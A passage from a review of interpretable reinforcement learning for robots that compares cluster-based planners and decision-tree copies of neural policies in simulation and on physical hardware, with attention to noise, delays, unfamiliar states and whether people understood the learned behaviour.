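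Even in simulation, the program had too few prototypes after 100 steps of exploration to distinguish the starting state from the goal. The robot often overshot the prototype it was trying to match and ended up in another cluster. When it stalled, the researchers moved it to a random place, which a program can't do with a physical robot. They never ran the second and third phases on the real Pioneer.

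This shows how much a clustering method can depend on details of the original simulation. It isn't strong evidence that SODA fails on hardware, because the simulated robot didn't learn the task either and had far less time to explore than Provost and colleagues' robot.

### Planning with learned groups

Newer research uses groups of states to plan which objects a robot should move. *Learning Discrete Abstractions for Visual Rearrangement Tasks Using Vision-Guided Graph Coloring* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2025) tested such a method on images from a camera mounted on a physical UR10 arm. The method groups images of a table and connects the groups with the "pick" and "place" actions that lead from one to another. Pick and place must alternate, and no two actions may lead from one group to the same next group. Among the groupings that satisfy these rules, the method looks for one in which images in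 the same group have objects in similar places.

In the easier task, the arm had to rearrange two interchangeable fruits among three places. The harder task had four fruits of two colours and six places. The system received 150 pairs of start and goal images for each task and produced a valid plan for 94% of the pairs in the easier task and 70% in the harder one.

The researchers checked each plan against a graph from a matching simulation and assumed that every pick and place would work, so these percentages don't measure whether the arm carried out the plans. In the harder task, most failures probably came from assigning an image to the wrong group. When the researchers ignored such errors, the system found a valid plan for 95% of the pairs. The drop to 70% would be expected if the system assigned about 86% of images to the right group, because the start and goal images both have to be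 grouped correctly.

On the easier task, the graph built from simulated images contained all the possible transitions between arrangements, while the graph built from real images contained 86% of them.

STRIPS-WM, a later system by the same researchers, also planned from photographs of a real table, but it controlled a robot arm only in a physics simulation. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) used only a simulated robot, a UR10e arm that moved two to four blocks. The program received the exact position and type of every block.

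One network in this system describes the blocks with yes/no symbols, and a planning program uses the symbols to propose plans. A second network predicts where the blocks would end up and rejects plans that would miss the goal. If no plan passes, the program searches for one using the predicted positions directly. Plans that passed the check succeeded 94% of the time.

The second network is necessary because the symbols leave out details that can affect whether an action works. For goals created with five random actions, planning with the symbols alone succeeded 22% of the time. This rose to 29% when the planner also considered less likely results of each action, and the complete system succeeded 60% of the time. Its success rate rose to 72% when it could observe the blocks again after an action and make a new plan. On a physical robot, the new observation would come from a camera and contain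 its own errors.

### A readable policy on a real pendulum

In *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024) distilled a neural network into a decision tree and ran both on the same physical device. A cart on a 1.5-metre track had to swing up a metal rod and balance it. The state was the rod's angle and angular speed and the cart's position and speed. Every tenth of a second, the policy chose to move left, move right or do nothing.

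The researchers first trained trees on recordings of the network controlling the cart, but these trees rarely got the rod upright. They then let the best tree control the cart, recorded the states it reached and the action the network would have taken in each, added these to the dataset, and trained new trees on it. After seven rounds, the best tree had an average return of 7,595, compared with the network's 7,139.

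The tree's score is probably a little too high. The researchers trained ten trees in every round, ran each for five episodes, and chose the one with the best average. The winner's score comes from those same five episodes, so it may partly reflect luck. The network's score is an average over 100 episodes. The experiment still shows that a tree can do about as well as a network on a real machine, despite sensor noise, delays and wear.

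This success also supports the earlier concern about copying errors. The first trees, which learned only from the network's own episodes, failed. Some of the later trees succeeded after learning from examples of what to do in states that a tree had reached. Deproost and colleagues' cluster-based copies might benefit from the same procedure.

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, used a similar procedure to copy networks that control a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The network and the copy took turns choosing actions while the program recorded what the network would have done. When they didn't take turns, the copies walked unsteadily. Copies built from many small decision trees accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the network's actions and walked for the whole test. Copies in the form of short formulas,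 which would have been the easiest to read, accounted for 66% to 73% of the variation and walked for only a couple of gait cycles.

The pendulum tree is also hard to read. It has 498 end points and about 3,000 adjustable numbers, only 36% fewer than the network. A person can trace a single decision in at most ten steps, but each step compares a weighted sum of the four readings with a threshold. Engelhardt and colleagues expect that smaller trees could solve the task but haven't yet tested any.

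Such tests take a long time on hardware. An episode can last 100 seconds, and the researchers wait another 90 seconds for the rod to stop moving. Testing ten trees for five episodes each therefore takes up to 2.6 hours per round. Akrour, Tateo and Peters could repeat their experiments 25 times for each setting because they used a simulator.

### Why simulation may flatter these methods

*If a robot uses one controller per cluster, a small sensor error near a boundary can make it use the wrong one.* In Deproost and colleagues' three-cell policy for MountainCar, for example, a stationary car crosses from the middle cell to the right one at a position of about −0.372, if straight-line distance decides which centre is nearest. At −0.377, the middle controller pushes left with a force of 0.87. If a sensor misread this position as −0.367, an error of less than 1% of the track, the right controller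 would push right with a force of 1.

A controller that blends its clusters, like the one by Akrour, Tateo and Peters, would change its action more gradually than one that switches between them. The tree by Engelhardt and colleagues worked despite noise, but their network also chose between three fixed actions, so it could switch just as abruptly. None of the hardware studies measured how often noise made a robot switch clusters.

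Dimensionality reduction can make a robot less sensitive to noise. In a simulation by van Hoof and colleagues, an agent had to swing up a pendulum using 800 pixel values. When they added noise of about 1% to each pixel, an agent using the raw pixels could no longer learn the task, but one using five learned coordinates still could. The small errors add up across pixels. A typical error of 0.01 in each of 800 values moves an image 0.01 × √800 ≈ 0.28 from its original position, as far as changing a single pixel by 28% of its range. A learned coordinate can average out many of these errors. The effect of noise therefore depends on the method, and an advantage of reduced coordinates might not show up in simulations without noise.

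*Real robots reach states that the data didn't cover.* K-means assigns every new state to the nearest cluster, however far away it is, so a robot that has tipped over may still follow a rule for walking. The first pendulum trees failed because their data covered too few situations, and Dogangun and colleagues report that random exploration missed rare but critical transitions even in simulation. Physical robots also face situations that the simulator's designers may not have anticipated. On the real pendulum, friction in the hinge sometimes held the rod upright without action from the policy. That helped, but another unexpected effect could do harm.

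Some methods can detect unfamiliar states. OBELIX's program started a new cluster when a state matched no existing cluster. During training in simulation, Bitzer and colleagues stopped an episode when the GPLVM's uncertainty estimate, which rises away from the demonstrated poses, exceeded about one degree per joint. A physical robot would also need a safe way to stop in the middle of a movement.

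A simulated walking robot can receive its exact joint angles and speed at every step, whereas a physical robot has to measure or estimate them. Chebotar and colleagues tested how well their gripper could locate a spatula from a single grasp. Their best method was off by an average of 3 cm and 23 degrees, partly because the pressure sensors touched each other around such a thin object. They therefore compared pressure images using a similarity measure that tolerates small shifts.

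Delays can also make the state incomplete. If a motor responds late to the policy, the next state depends partly on an earlier action that the motor is still carrying out. The pendulum's four readings don't include that action, so they no longer have the Markov property. Two situations with identical readings could then need different actions, and no clustering of those readings could separate them. The network had learned on the physical device in an earlier project, and Engelhardt and colleagues trained the trees there too, so both could partly adapt to its usual delay. A policy trained in a simulator without delays could not have adapted to it.

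These problems also affect neural networks, so a lower score on hardware wouldn't by itself be evidence against clusters. A fair test would run a network and its readable copy on the same robot, as Engelhardt and colleagues did, and then add known amounts of noise and delay to see whose performance drops faster.

### Did people understand the physical robots?

None of the hardware studies tested whether people understood what the robot had learned. Mahadevan and Connell measured rewards and pushing, Chebotar et al. and van Hoof et al. measured how well their robots performed, and Engelhardt et al. compared returns and counted parameters. Any interpretations of clusters or coordinates were the researchers' own. Bitzer et al. needed a person to choose good poses but didn't test whether that person could predict the resulting movements.

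In the studies of human understanding, participants did not interact with a physical robot. Pandya and colleagues' participants worked with robots in a video game, and Cruz and colleagues' participants saw a real robot only in images and videos.

A readable policy may also need translation before it helps someone who works beside a robot. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), which combines decision trees with simple controllers for tasks such as driving, acknowledges that an output such as a steering angle may not mean much to the system's users. A bystander could at least see which way the pendulum's cart moves, but a list of correct motor commands for a robot with 19 joints would tell them very little about where its hands were about to go.
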